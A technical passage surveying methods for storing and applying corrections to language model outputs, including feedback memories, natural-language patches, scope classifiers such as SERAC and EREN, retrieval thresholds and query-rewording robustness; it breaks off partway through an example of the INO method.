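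The 98% result was largely due to the task. There were only five kinds of request, so a few clarifications covered most of them, and requests of the same kind used similar words. Ethical judgements were harder. For example, filling in a false time sheet and telling one's parents "I am studying" while at a party both come under lying to authority in the dataset, but they have almost no words in common. On these questions, the memory raised the score from 34.4 to 45.2 with the help of an extra model that predicts what feedback a new query would attract, then searches the store for similar feedback. Using an ordinary sentence embedding instead raised the score to only 38.5.

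Madaan and colleagues assume that similar queries produce similar errors, so feedback on one query can be reused for others like it. This is reasonable for one person's vocabulary, but another user might say "similar to" and want a homophone. The experiments involved one user at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that entries from several users could conflict.

### General advice and the corrector

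A clarification states what the user meant. Advice such as "get in a car before driving" is harder to use, because the system has to work out which part of an output it applies to. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) trained a second model, the corrector, to do this. Their system, FBNet, repairs scripts (ordered lists of steps towards a goal) written by a fixed model with 11 billion parameters. One script for seeing an alligator allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. The corrector takes the script and the advice and writes an edit that inserts, removes or reorders a step, and ordinary code applies the edit. The team trained the corrector on 843 examples from crowdworkers.

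In the first experiment, the corrector received advice that a person had written about the script it had to repair. It produced exactly the right edit 38% of the time, against 3.5% for a corrector trained without advice. The abstract gives the improvement as up to 30 points. Exact match undercounts correct edits, since it treats "picking a book" and "choosing a book" as different. In a sample of the failures, about 32% were correct edits in another form, and the researchers therefore estimate a true accuracy of about 70%. But 32% of the 62% that failed adds only 20 points, which would bring the accuracy to about 58%.

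The second experiment tested whether advice on one script could be used to repair another. The researchers made a variant of each of 72 test scripts to which the same edit applied, for example by changing "box" to "carton" or replacing lifting blinds with opening an oven door. The system worked through a random mixture of scripts, stored the advice it received, and retrieved advice for a new script if its cosine similarity to an earlier one reached 0.9. Exact repairs of the variants rose from 6.9% to 16.7%, a gain of almost 10 points, although the gain stated in the abstract is up to 7.

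The second task is harder because the advice must already be in the store and the system has to find it. The system compares whole scripts, although only a shared error matters. But retrieval accounts for the smaller part of the difference. When the researchers supplied the right advice for every variant, the corrector still repaired only 22.2%, so perfect retrieval would have gained about 15 points, compared with about 35 in the first experiment. These scripts were evidently harder for the corrector to repair. The estimates are rough because, with 72 variants, each script accounts for 1.4 points.

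The wording and relevance of the advice also matter. When people phrased the same advice in different ways, the corrector produced an identical result only about 60% of the time. With irrelevant advice taken from a similar-looking script, its accuracy fell to 3%, no better than with no advice.

### Rules with a condition

A rule includes the condition under which it applies. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) store corrections of the form "if c, then q", where c is a condition and q a consequence. Their rule "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" should change the model's reading of "The tacos were the bomb" but not of "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant".

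Their system has two trained parts besides the original model f. The gate g estimates the probability that the condition holds for an input x. The interpreter I makes a new prediction from the input and the consequence. The system blends the two predictions:

Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 0.30 probability of being positive, the interpreter gives it 0.95, and the gate value is 0.90. The combined probability is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, so the review now counts as positive. For the sentence about the police, a gate value of 0.02 would leave the original prediction almost unchanged. If the consequence is a label, as in "if the review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", the system uses that label in place of the interpreter's prediction. When the store holds several rules, the system applies only the one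 with the highest gate value.

The gate and interpreter learn from synthetic examples before deployment, and the operator can then add rules without further training. To make the interpreter use the rules, the researchers replaced informative words with invented ones such as "wug", which might mean "good" in one example and "bad" in the next, so that only the rule gives the meaning. CASPER's random label numbers serve the same purpose. On tests where the rule supplied essential information, accuracy was 70.6% with the invented words in training and 55.6% without them.

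The researchers used T5-large, a bigger version of CASPER's base model, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The table covers two of their tests. In one, each review praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, and a rule specified which of the two should decide the label. The other used slang such as "bomb" and "dope", with a control set that used the same words literally. All scores are percentages.

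| Method | Mixed reviews: label matches the rule | Out-of-scope reviews: label unchanged | Slang: accuracy | Literal meanings: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 52.1 | – | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Text-matching rule | 55.1 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Rule pasted into the input | 55.7 | 97.6 | 85.2 | 70.1 |
| Gate and interpreter | 79.6 | 99.4 | 93.2 | 100.0 |

The gated rules corrected more than half of the mixed reviews that the model would otherwise have labelled against the rule, with a spillover of 0.6%. Pasting the rule into the input worked poorly because the model tended to copy the label it saw there. These models had no general training in following instructions, so pasting would probably work better with a current model. The literal-meaning control is still a good test to reuse, since it consists entirely of near misses.

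The gate was less reliable on a second task, deciding from a text whether two people are married. Seven rules together raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65.5 to 72.9. Used alone, six of the seven lowered it, in one case to 49.4. The gate often gave high values to rules whose conditions were false, but it ranked the rules fairly well, so a better rule usually scored highest when all seven were available. Even then, the top rule's condition was true in only 42.9% of the cases where the prediction changed. This is a risk for operators who write hotfixes one at a time, because the first rule in a new store has no others to be ranked against.

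Murty and colleagues also compared the rules with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match one rule on reviews that mention stars, or the seven rules on marriage. On slang, 16 examples were enough, but accuracy on the literal meanings fell as fine-tuning continued.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026), a recent system for agents, keeps a correction separate from its condition. In its example, a database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly uses `age > 18`. The system tries `age >= 18`, checks that the result improves, and saves the repair together with the requirement to include the boundary value. A later request for people strictly above 18 is similar, but the repair doesn't apply, so a trained selector has to decide whether to use the saved record or no record at all.

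### Explanations of past errors

Some errors come from a faulty method rather than from a particular phrase. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) corrects such errors with a short text distilled from explanations of a few past mistakes. The system places the same text before every query, without retrieving anything.

To choose the mistakes, the researchers ran a model on training questions and collected its wrong answers. They represented each question and answer by the model's internal state after it read them, then grouped similar errors with k-means, a standard clustering method. From each group they took the error nearest the centre. A person wrote an explanation of the error and revised it until the model, shown its wrong answer and the explanation, got the question right. If several attempts failed, they moved to the next error in the group. Between 4 and 11 explanations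 were enough for each model and benchmark.

One question from CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning, uses invented events. Blorn causes Fizo, either of them causes Plim, and Plim leads through further steps to Jext. Given that Plim has happened, would Jext occur without Fizo? The model answered no, although Blorn could still cause Plim. According to the explanation, Fizo is assumed to have been prevented. One summary of such explanations is an instruction to treat "A or B" as two causes that are each sufficient, which applies to many questions about other events.

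GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidate summaries for each model and benchmark. To pick one, the researchers measured how each explanation shifted the model's internal state and looked for the summary that caused the most similar shifts:

score(s) = Σ wᵢ · cos(shift from explanation i, shift from summary s)

The weight wᵢ is the share of errors that fall in the group explanation i represents, so common mistakes count for more. The chosen summaries added an average of 162 tokens to the input.

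The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across 11 Gemma and Qwen models, compared with asking the model to reason step by step. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ReasonIF tests whether a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. The retrieval method finds the most similar question that the model has already solved correctly and shows it to the model with its solution.

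| Added to the input | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved solved example | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |
| FLEx summary | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| Summary of unverified explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of correct solutions | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Verified explanations, not summarised | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

FLEx beat the retrieved example in 23 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark, but lost on all three benchmarks with the two smallest Qwen models. On GSM8K, those two models account for most of retrieval's average gain. Imitating a complete solution may be easier for a small model than applying a principle. The retrieved examples were the model's successes, not stored corrections of its errors, so the comparison doesn't settle whether an explanation beats a corrected exemplar.

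Verification appears to matter a lot, but people wrote the verified explanations and GPT-4o mini wrote the others, so authorship could explain part of the difference. *No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better on mathematics, on average, when the prompt showed wrong and right answers side by side without explanations. This is compatible with the FLEx results, because unsummarised explanations also did badly on mathematics there, and FLEx gave its "correct solutions" to the summariser instead of directly to the model.

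The summaries carried over only weakly to a different benchmark. Qwen-7B gained 8.1 points on CounterBench from its own summary and 1.45 on CLadder, another test of counterfactual reasoning. Avsian and colleagues report net accuracy, which doesn't show how many right answers became wrong. Since the summary precedes every query, an operator would need to check for such errors on unrelated queries too.

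### What a complaint has to contain

Users seldom write verified explanations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much users' shorter complaints help. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error: reversing cause and effect, omitting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, and inverting a logical condition. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with and without a simulated complaint. The table shows the percentage of revisions that fixed the error, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

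| Complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Names the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Gives the correction | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Each extra piece of information helped overall, and the smaller model gained more. The researchers tried the two vaguer complaints on only a subset of the prompts, and the paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen3-8B than its tables do, so small differences mean little. For errors that reversed cause and effect, a bare "wrong" lowered Gemini's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. Naming the problem helped with all four types of error.

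As in FBNet's first experiment, the complaint always concerned the answer being revised, so the figures measure how useful a complaint is for revising that answer. A stored complaint would also have to suit later queries. In real conversations, a screening model classified only 47.9% of complaints as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, which would be a poor correction to show to everyone who asks for one.

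Newer systems therefore process feedback before storing it. *MindMemOS* (2026) leaves corrections out of its lasting memory if they concern only the current task. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes FLARE, which uses a language model to turn free-text complaints into factual statements and style guidelines. It stores both with a reworded question. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) has the model write general guidelines to files it can open in later tasks.

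Letting another model approve the results is risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge compare two revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, one made with feedback and one without. In real conversations where their first check found that only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. The first check agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, but the judge also did poorly on the inserted errors, choosing the repaired answer 54.6% of the time. It seems to favour improvements in style.

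### Choosing a form

For a single wrong output, an exemplar or a fact is usually better than a rule. An exemplar suits a command or a database query, where the model has to reproduce a structure. A fact suits the Acme error, because the model also needs to know who the chief executive is to answer questions with different answers, such as which university that person attended. A rule would add a condition that the operator or the gate could get wrong, with little benefit when only one answer needs to change.

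A rule is more useful when the operator can describe where a class of errors occurs, such as in restaurant reviews that use slang. If the errors come from the same faulty method but share no recognisable wording, a verified explanation is worth trying, preferably in a service where most queries call for the method it explains. User feedback can supply the material for any of these forms, and is most useful when a complaint includes the correction.

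Some classes of error need more than one form of stored correction. If the model gives a former chief executive as the current one for fifty companies, fifty stored facts will correct those answers. A rule to look up the current holder of a post before answering could also cover other companies, but only if the model has a source to consult, since the rule contains no names.

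## Deciding whether a stored fix applies to a query

A search for the nearest stored fix always finds one, even when the query is about the weather. If the system showed the model that fix every time, a correction meant for one question about Acme could affect answers to everything else. The simplest safeguard is a threshold:

use the best-matching fix if s₁ ≥ τ; otherwise leave the model alone.

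Here s₁ is the similarity between the query and the closest stored fix, and τ is a cut-off that the operator sets. INLAY, an experimental system that Singh (2026) describes in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, adds two more conditions:

s₁ − s₂ ≥ m and r ≥ ρ.

The margin m compares the best score with the second-best, s₂. If two fixes match almost equally well, the system has little basis for choosing between them and uses neither. The score r measures whether the query concerns both the same subject and the same relation as the fix. The Acme fix has the subject Acme and the relation "chief executive of". "Where is Acme based?" has the same subject but a different relation, so its r should be low.

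The table applies these rules to the four Acme queries. The scores are invented, and the cut-offs are τ = 0.75, m = 0.10 and ρ = 0.50. The store also contains a fix about Acme's finance director.

| Query | s₁ | s₂ | r | Should the fix apply? | Threshold alone | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Acme's chief executive? | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| Who runs Acme? | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
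| Where did Acme's chief executive study? | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.20 | yes | yes | no (wrong) |
| Who ran Acme in 2015? | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.85 | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the near miss about 2015 scores higher than the question about where the chief executive studied. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, point out that such pairs are common, and that adding a condition such as a date can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

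The two extra conditions make the results slightly worse in this example. The relation check blocks a question whose answer does depend on the fix, and it lets the near miss through because that question asks about the same post at a different time. But the relation check and the margin can prevent other errors. "Where is Acme based?" might have a similarity of 0.78 but a relation score of 0.10, so the relation check would block it. "Who is Acme's chair?" might score 0.81 against the chief executive fix and 0.79 against the finance director fix, and the margin would rule out both. An operator who stores several wordings of one fix should measure the margin against the highest-scoring fix with a different answer, because otherwise the duplicates would block each other.

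### What a strict threshold costs

The best data on thresholds come from semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new query resembles an old one. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that many use a single fixed threshold. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested fixed thresholds on pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches would have returned an answer that didn't address the question. With a second model to re-rank the matches and a threshold of 0.97, the share of wrong matches fell to 3%, but the cache found only about a fifth of the matches it should have.

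Missing that many matches is acceptable for a cache because the model then answers the query itself. When a hotfix system misses a match, the user gets the old error again. A false match is also less harmful for a hotfix system, because the model may ignore an irrelevant fix, whereas a cache returns the stored answer directly. Both differences favour a lower threshold for hotfixes than for caches, provided the model is good at ignoring fixes that don't apply.

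### Thresholds that vary

One cut-off for the whole store is crude, since a short question about a company may have many more close neighbours than a long one about a tax rule. vCache, a semantic cache that *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes, therefore fits a separate curve for each stored entry:

P(stored answer is correct | similarity s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − θ)))

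The stored answer has a 50% chance of being right at similarity θ, and γ sets how steeply the probability curve rises. With θ = 0.85 and γ = 40, a similarity of 0.90 gives a probability of 88%, and 0.80 gives 12%. vCache then uses a cautious estimate from the curve to keep errors within a limit the user sets.

Hotfixes can't easily copy this. Whenever a cache sends a query to the model, the new answer shows whether the cached one would have been correct, which gives the cache a label. But the model's own answer to the Acme question is "Hale", and comparing the fix with that answer would count the fix as an error, so somebody has to label the matches by hand or write test queries.

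RECIPE, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*, sets the threshold separately for each query. It trains an extra entry, the Knowledge Sentinel, that stands for "no relevant fix". The system uses the best fix only if it matches the query better than the sentinel does:

q · k > q · Θ

where q, k and Θ are the embeddings of the query, the fix and the sentinel. With 1,000 fixes in the store, a version with a fixed threshold scored 86.6% on rephrased questions, against 92.3% with the sentinel. It left 88.6% of unrelated answers unchanged, against 95.4%. Moving a fixed threshold would usually improve one of these figures at the expense of the other, so an improvement in both is encouraging. The version without the sentinel also had a different training objective, which may explain part of the gap.

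GRACE, the method in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), gives each fix its own matching radius. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers (an activation) to the next. For each fix, GRACE stores the activation at one layer for the query the model got wrong, and trains a replacement for that layer's output that leads to the right answer. If a later query's activation falls within the radius of the nearest stored one, GRACE swaps in the replacement. Otherwise the model runs as before.

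GRACE adjusts the radii as corrections accumulate. When a new error lies near an existing fix and has the same right answer, GRACE widens the existing radius to cover it. When the right answer is different, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the two points, so that neither covers the other. These rules let 137 entries cover 1,000 corrections in a small question-answering model.

Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a larger starting radius improved GRACE's answers to rephrasings it had not seen, but interfered more with unrelated queries. Their stream of corrections included other rephrasings of the same questions, which gave GRACE several chances to cover the right region. GRACE did much worse with a single fix when Chen and colleagues tested it alongside RECIPE on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. It scored between 11% and 33% on rephrasings across three datasets and left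 more than 98% of unrelated answers unchanged. The unedited model averaged 26% on rephrasings from the same datasets, so GRACE seems to have added almost nothing there. With such a narrow radius, a fix applies to little beyond the exact query it was stored for.

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, report similar results on newer models. On Qwen3-8B, GRACE answered at most 1.1% of rephrased questions correctly and left at least 97% of out-of-scope answers unchanged. Singh reports that GRACE scored zero on one benchmark and blames the narrow radius. But in those tests GRACE failed even on the stored questions, which it answered almost perfectly in the single-fix test on Llama-2, so something else may have gone wrong.

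ALOE builds its matching rule into one layer of the model and trains it on near misses about the same subject. For example, a question about a person's employer should not trigger a fix about their birthplace. In a test with 16 such distractors per query, the trained rule picked the right fix 86% of the time, compared with 31% for the model's raw activations. It wrongly accepted 4.2% of the negatives. When Li and colleagues built the rule into a full editor, though, only 22% to 47% of rephrased questions got the right answer. Most rephrasings failed to trigger the rule. On a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), the gate averaged 0.057 for rephrasings and 0.86 for stored questions.

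### SERAC's trained scope classifier

SERAC treats scope as a prediction problem and trains a model for it. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built it from three parts around an unchanged base model f. The edit memory is a list of fixes. The scope classifier g estimates the probability that a query x falls within the scope of a stored fix z. The counterfactual model h is a second, often much smaller language model that answers the query as if the fix were true. If z* is the fix with the highest probability, then

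answer(x) = h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise.

For example, someone can store the fix "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative" for a chatbot that says it likes bananas. When a user asks what it thinks of bananas, the classifier matches the question to the fix, and both go to the counterfactual model instead of the base model. The counterfactual model replies that it doesn't like bananas because they are too sweet.

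Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of fixes and queries, each labelled by whether the query was in scope. They trained the counterfactual model separately, on in-scope queries with their corrected answers. An operator can add a fix afterwards without more training. Neither the classifier nor the counterfactual model needs access to the base model's weights, so the same two worked with T5 models of several sizes.

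The researchers measured edit success and drawdown. Edit success is the share of in-scope queries that get the right answer after the edit. It resembles reach, but also counts answers that the base model would have got right anyway. Drawdown is the same as spillover, the share of out-of-scope queries whose answer changes.

Earlier tests used rephrasings as the in-scope queries and random questions as the out-of-scope ones. Mitchell and colleagues added harder queries of both kinds. After the fix "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", a hard in-scope query might be a question about where Johnson is prime minister, or whether Theresa May is prime minister. They found hard out-of-scope queries by looking for questions with a high cosine similarity to the stored one. For a fix about the class of the warship USS Lawrence, one such query was about the class of USS Sumner.

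With ten fixes stored, SERAC had an edit success of 98.6% and a drawdown of 0.9% on the ordinary question-answering test. On the hard version, edit success was 91.3% and drawdown was 2.8%. The next table breaks down the hard-version results by type of query. The last column shows how often the counterfactual model answers correctly when given the query and the fix.

| Type of query | Classifier correct (%) | Counterfactual model correct (%) |
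|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| In scope, hard | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6 | 12.3 |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7 | 4.2 |

Multiplying the two rates for hard in-scope queries gives about 84%, and nearly all the loss comes from the classifier. The last column shows that if the classifier sends an out-of-scope query to the counterfactual model, the answer will almost certainly be wrong.

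A further test kept the same classifier but gave the matching fix to the base model instead of the counterfactual model. Edit success on the hard test fell from 91.3% to 27.8%, while drawdown stayed about the same. The base model, a T5, had not been trained to use fixes, so it mostly didn't follow them. An operator who saw only the overall score might have wrongly blamed the classifier.

SERAC was less selective in a fact-checking test, where the classifier got only 70.6% of hard out-of-scope claims right. Many of the claims contain numbers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a statement about 105,000 coronavirus deaths and one about 111,000 may have nearly the same embedding, although a fix for one shouldn't change the verdict on the other. Their default classifier embeds the query and the fix separately and compares the embeddings. An alternative reads the query and the fix together,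 so it can compare the numbers directly. With a small classifier of this type, drawdown fell from 24.7% to 7.4%, and edit success rose from 79.2% to 83.1%. But this classifier has to process the query again for every fix it considers. One remedy is to use embeddings to shortlist fixes and run the slower classifier only on those.

Later editors still separate finding a fix from deciding whether to use it. *MEMOIR* (2025) classifies each query as matching a stored edit, rephrasing one, or irrelevant before using its memory of edits. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) presents VICE, an editor for questions about images, which retrieves a candidate fix and then uses a trained check to decide whether it applies to the query.

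### Letting the language model judge relevance

A trained classifier learns what is in scope from examples, so its decisions depend on which examples it was given. EREN ("Edit models by REading Notes"), introduced in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses the language model itself to decide whether a fix applies. It stores each fix as a note, written as a plain sentence, and retrieves the five notes closest to the query. EREN then shows the model these notes with the question and asks it to say if the question can't be answered from them. If the model says so, EREN asks the question again without the notes.

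Chen and colleagues tested EREN on CounterFact, a benchmark that changes facts and checks whether an edited model states the new version. The benchmark already had out-of-scope questions about neighbouring subjects, and they added others about the same subject but a different relation. If the fix names the current US president, one such question asks where the president lives. They stored 1,024 fixes and measured the percentage of out-of-scope answers that stayed the same, which is 100% minus the spillover.

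| Method | Neighbouring subject: answers unchanged (%) | Same subject: answers unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 89.3 | 33.1 |
| SERAC trained with added negatives | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| Notes shown in a single step | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| EREN | 97.0 | 95.9 |

SERAC changed two-thirds of the answers about the same subject, probably because its classifier had learned that a matching subject was enough for a fix to apply. Training on similar questions as negatives reduced this spillover to almost 37%. The single-step method uses the same kind of language model as EREN but has it answer with the notes in view, without a separate relevance check. It did worse than SERAC on both kinds of question, so EREN's advantage comes from checking relevance first, not just from using a more capable model.

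These SERAC results look very different from the 96.7% accuracy that Mitchell and colleagues reported on hard out-of-scope queries. Mitchell and colleagues chose near misses for their similar wording, and these could concern a different subject, such as another ship. They also used a store of only ten fixes and trained and tested on similar data. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on one dataset and tested it on another to see how it handled unfamiliar queries. A team with training data from its own service could expect better results than 33.1%, but that data would still need to include near misses on the same subject as a fix.

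EREN also kept 96.9% of in-scope answers correct, the same as SERAC. EREN depends on a model that can follow instructions. With a version of T5 that had no instruction training, the combined score for in-scope and out-of-scope queries halved, mostly because irrelevant notes changed more answers. On questions that draw on several fixes, retrieving more notes raised the success rate from 38.9% to 70.7%, but the share of unrelated answers left unchanged fell from 95.7% to 89.1%.

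The paper also compares EREN and SERAC on fixes turned into questions of the form "Is it true that…?". EREN got 100% right and SERAC got none. SERAC's counterfactual model did fail here, since it would reply "Boris Johnson" to a question that needed a yes or no. But the comparison is less informative than it looks, because the right answer was always "yes" and a model that always agreed would also have scored 100%.

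Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 128 examples from the original CounterFact benchmark and found wrong labels on 36.9% of the out-of-scope questions and 12.5% of the in-scope ones. They filtered the data automatically before the test, and a second sample contained no errors. Published spillover figures from the unfiltered version may partly reflect wrong labels.

The main drawback of this approach is the extra model call. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* raises the same objection to using a language model to judge cache matches, since it delays many requests. Because EREN always retrieves five notes, it runs the relevance check even when the query is unrelated to all of them. An operator could skip the check when the best similarity falls below a low threshold, which would exclude obviously unrelated queries and leave the difficult ones to the model.

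### When every test question needs a fix

SERAC and EREN did well on tests with out-of-scope questions. Singh's August 2026 preprint examines how much a perfect scope decision could improve results on CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE-CF, three benchmarks of edited facts without such questions.

INLAY can respond to a query in three ways. It can recite the stored answer, let the model reason over the retrieved text, or abstain and leave the model alone. Reciting works by raising the score of each word of the stored answer as the model generates its reply. Singh ran the available actions on 1,689 queries and recorded which ones gave the right answer. This made it possible to calculate the score of a perfect router, which always picks an action that works if there is one. The gap between this score and the score of a fixed policy is the headroom:

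headroom = accuracy of the perfect router − accuracy of the fixed policy

The fixed policy was one line of code that recited the stored answer where its form allowed that, otherwise reasoned over the retrieved text, and never abstained. It scored 78.74%, the same as the perfect router, so better routing could not have raised the score. Abstaining was correct on 19 queries, but another action also worked on each of them.

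This is because every test question is about an edited fact, and only the new answer counts as correct. For the Acme fix, the question would be who the chief executive is, and the correct answer would be "Ruiz". If the system didn't apply the fix, the model would answer "Hale" and be marked wrong. A system that applied its best match to every query could therefore get full marks for scope on these questions, and adding a classifier that sometimes rejected the match could only lower its score.

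To check this explanation, Singh removed the relevant edit from the store for half the queries, which made abstaining the right choice for them. Headroom rose to 4.2 percentage points overall, with 7.85 points on the altered half and 0.25 on the rest. Abstaining was now the only successful action on 52 queries, which is still few, perhaps because abstaining only earns a point when the model can answer correctly without help.

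Singh looked for this ceiling after INLAY's gate had lowered accuracy on MQuAKE-CF by up to 15.87 points. The gate relies on a verifier, a model that scores how well each retrieved fix fits the query. Raising the cut-off for this score from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the verifier already scored its wrong retrievals above 0.97. A threshold on the top score can't detect when a verifier has failed to tell candidates apart, as when it gives the top one 0.99 and four unrelated ones 0.98.

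The margins were more informative. Singh trained a small predictor on features such as the gap between candidates and the number that passed the threshold. On a dataset not used in training, the predictor ranked a reliable retrieval above an unreliable one about 96% of the time. It also gained 15.9 points in two of the conditions where the gate had done harm. But the one-line policy did equally well, so the gain came mainly from undoing that harm.

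In a separate test with 400 edits in the store, raising the required margin from 0 to 0.15 increased the share of unrelated answers left unchanged from 57% to 100%. INLAY's main results on individual facts couldn't show this benefit because the store held only one edit at a time, so there was no runner-up. The relation check was weaker, reducing the rate at which INLAY wrongly applied a fix from 97% to 67%. A programming error had left this check off in the published comparison on RippleEdits, a benchmark that includes other questions about the edited subject, but correcting the error barely changed those scores.

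The argument about missing negatives is convincing, and anyone can check it by reading the questions. The amount of room for improvement is much less certain, because Singh is the only author, the paper's models have only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and its out-of-scope queries are produced artificially, by deleting edits. With real near misses, the store would contain a fix that looked right, so there might be more room for improvement.

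SERAC's hard questions and EREN's same-subject questions both measure scope decisions, so the claim that current benchmarks can't do this at all is also too broad. CounterFact has its own questions about neighbouring subjects, which Singh left out of the 1,689 but reported in an appendix. INLAY left about 83% of its answers to those questions unchanged, so a better scope decision could have improved the result by up to 17 points. The zero applies to the questions about edited facts, which papers often use for their headline score.

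Most queries to a deployed service need no fix. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 queries concern a stored fix. A gate that accepts 95% of those and 1% of the rest would use a fix correctly 95 times and wrongly 999 times. Many of those 999 answers might be unaffected because the model ignores an irrelevant fix, but the operator can't assume so. Hand-written near misses test whether the gate can make fine distinctions, while a sample of ordinary traffic shows how often it accepts queries it shouldn't. Hazoom and colleagues also used such a sample to check their customer-support corrections.

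## Making a fix reachable from other wordings

A user who reports an error describes it in their own words, and the next person with the same problem will probably choose different ones. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, found that in each of five computer-related domains, the chance that two people spontaneously preferred the same term for an object was below 20%. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) cites studies that found more than fifty wordings for a single information need. A correction stored in the words of one complaint will match only some of those wordings.

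Embeddings reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) rewrote the question "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" in several styles and scored the search results from 0 to 1. ANCE, an embedding-based search system, scored 0.35 on the original wording, 0.63 on a version phrased as a voice request, and only 0.10 on a child's version about medicine that "makes me throw up".

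Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Out of Style* by rewriting thousands of questions from four datasets. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Across all styles, retrieval got about 15% worse in relative terms. Typing errors reduced performance by 18.5% and polite wording by 6.5%. The largest drop was 40%, for informal wording on one dataset. Re-sorting the results with a more accurate model improved the scores overall but left retrieval about as sensitive to wording as before.

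### Storing likely questions with the fix

The operator can't control how users word their questions but can change a fix's stored text. Doc2Query, an older search technique, uses a language model to write questions that a document answers, then adds them to the document before indexing. For a hotfix, the added questions would be other ways users might ask about the same error.

Adding text can also make a document harder to find. Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, found that generated text tends to help weak retrieval models and harm strong ones. On one benchmark, adding questions to the documents raised the weakest model's score from 38.4 to 41.5 and lowered the strongest model's from 73.6 to 68.2. They suspect the additions blur the differences between the best matches. A fix of one or two sentences may be especially vulnerable,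 since five added questions could easily outweigh the fact.

One remedy is to keep the questions in a separate index. Kuo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Doc2Query++*, compute one similarity for the original text and one for the best-matching question, then combine them:

score = (1 − α) · sim(query, text) + α · max over questions j of sim(query, question j)

They set α to 0.5. On a set of financial questions, the ranking score was 0.332 without added questions, 0.322 with the questions appended to the text, and 0.369 with the questions in a separate index. The separate index also scored highest on the other four datasets. But they used Contriever, which is among the weaker retrievers in the comparison by Weller and colleagues, so the gain might be smaller with a stronger retriever.

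Because this formula takes a maximum, storing another wording can raise a query's score but never lower it. This is true of near misses as well as paraphrases, so an operator who adds wordings should recheck the threshold that decides when a fix applies.

### Testing and rewriting each fix

Iterative Nugget Optimization (INO) also stores likely questions with each fix, but it then tests whether the system can find the fix and rewrites it if not. Each fix is a "factual nugget", a short document with a title and up to three sentences stating the corrected fact. Hazoom and colleagues developed INO for two assistants that their company, Mosaic AI, runs for business customers. One answers support questions, and the other reads support tickets and suggests replies. The median customer has about 450,000 documents, so the system could retrieve many other documents instead of a new fix.

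Their example begins with a user who asked why an analyst couldn't reset a teammate's password from the admin panel. The assistant replied that anyone with access to the panel could do it. The user marked this as wrong and explained that in version 8.2 of the portal, only someone with the Workspace Owner role can reset passwords, while analysts can view but not reset. INO handles the correction in five steps:

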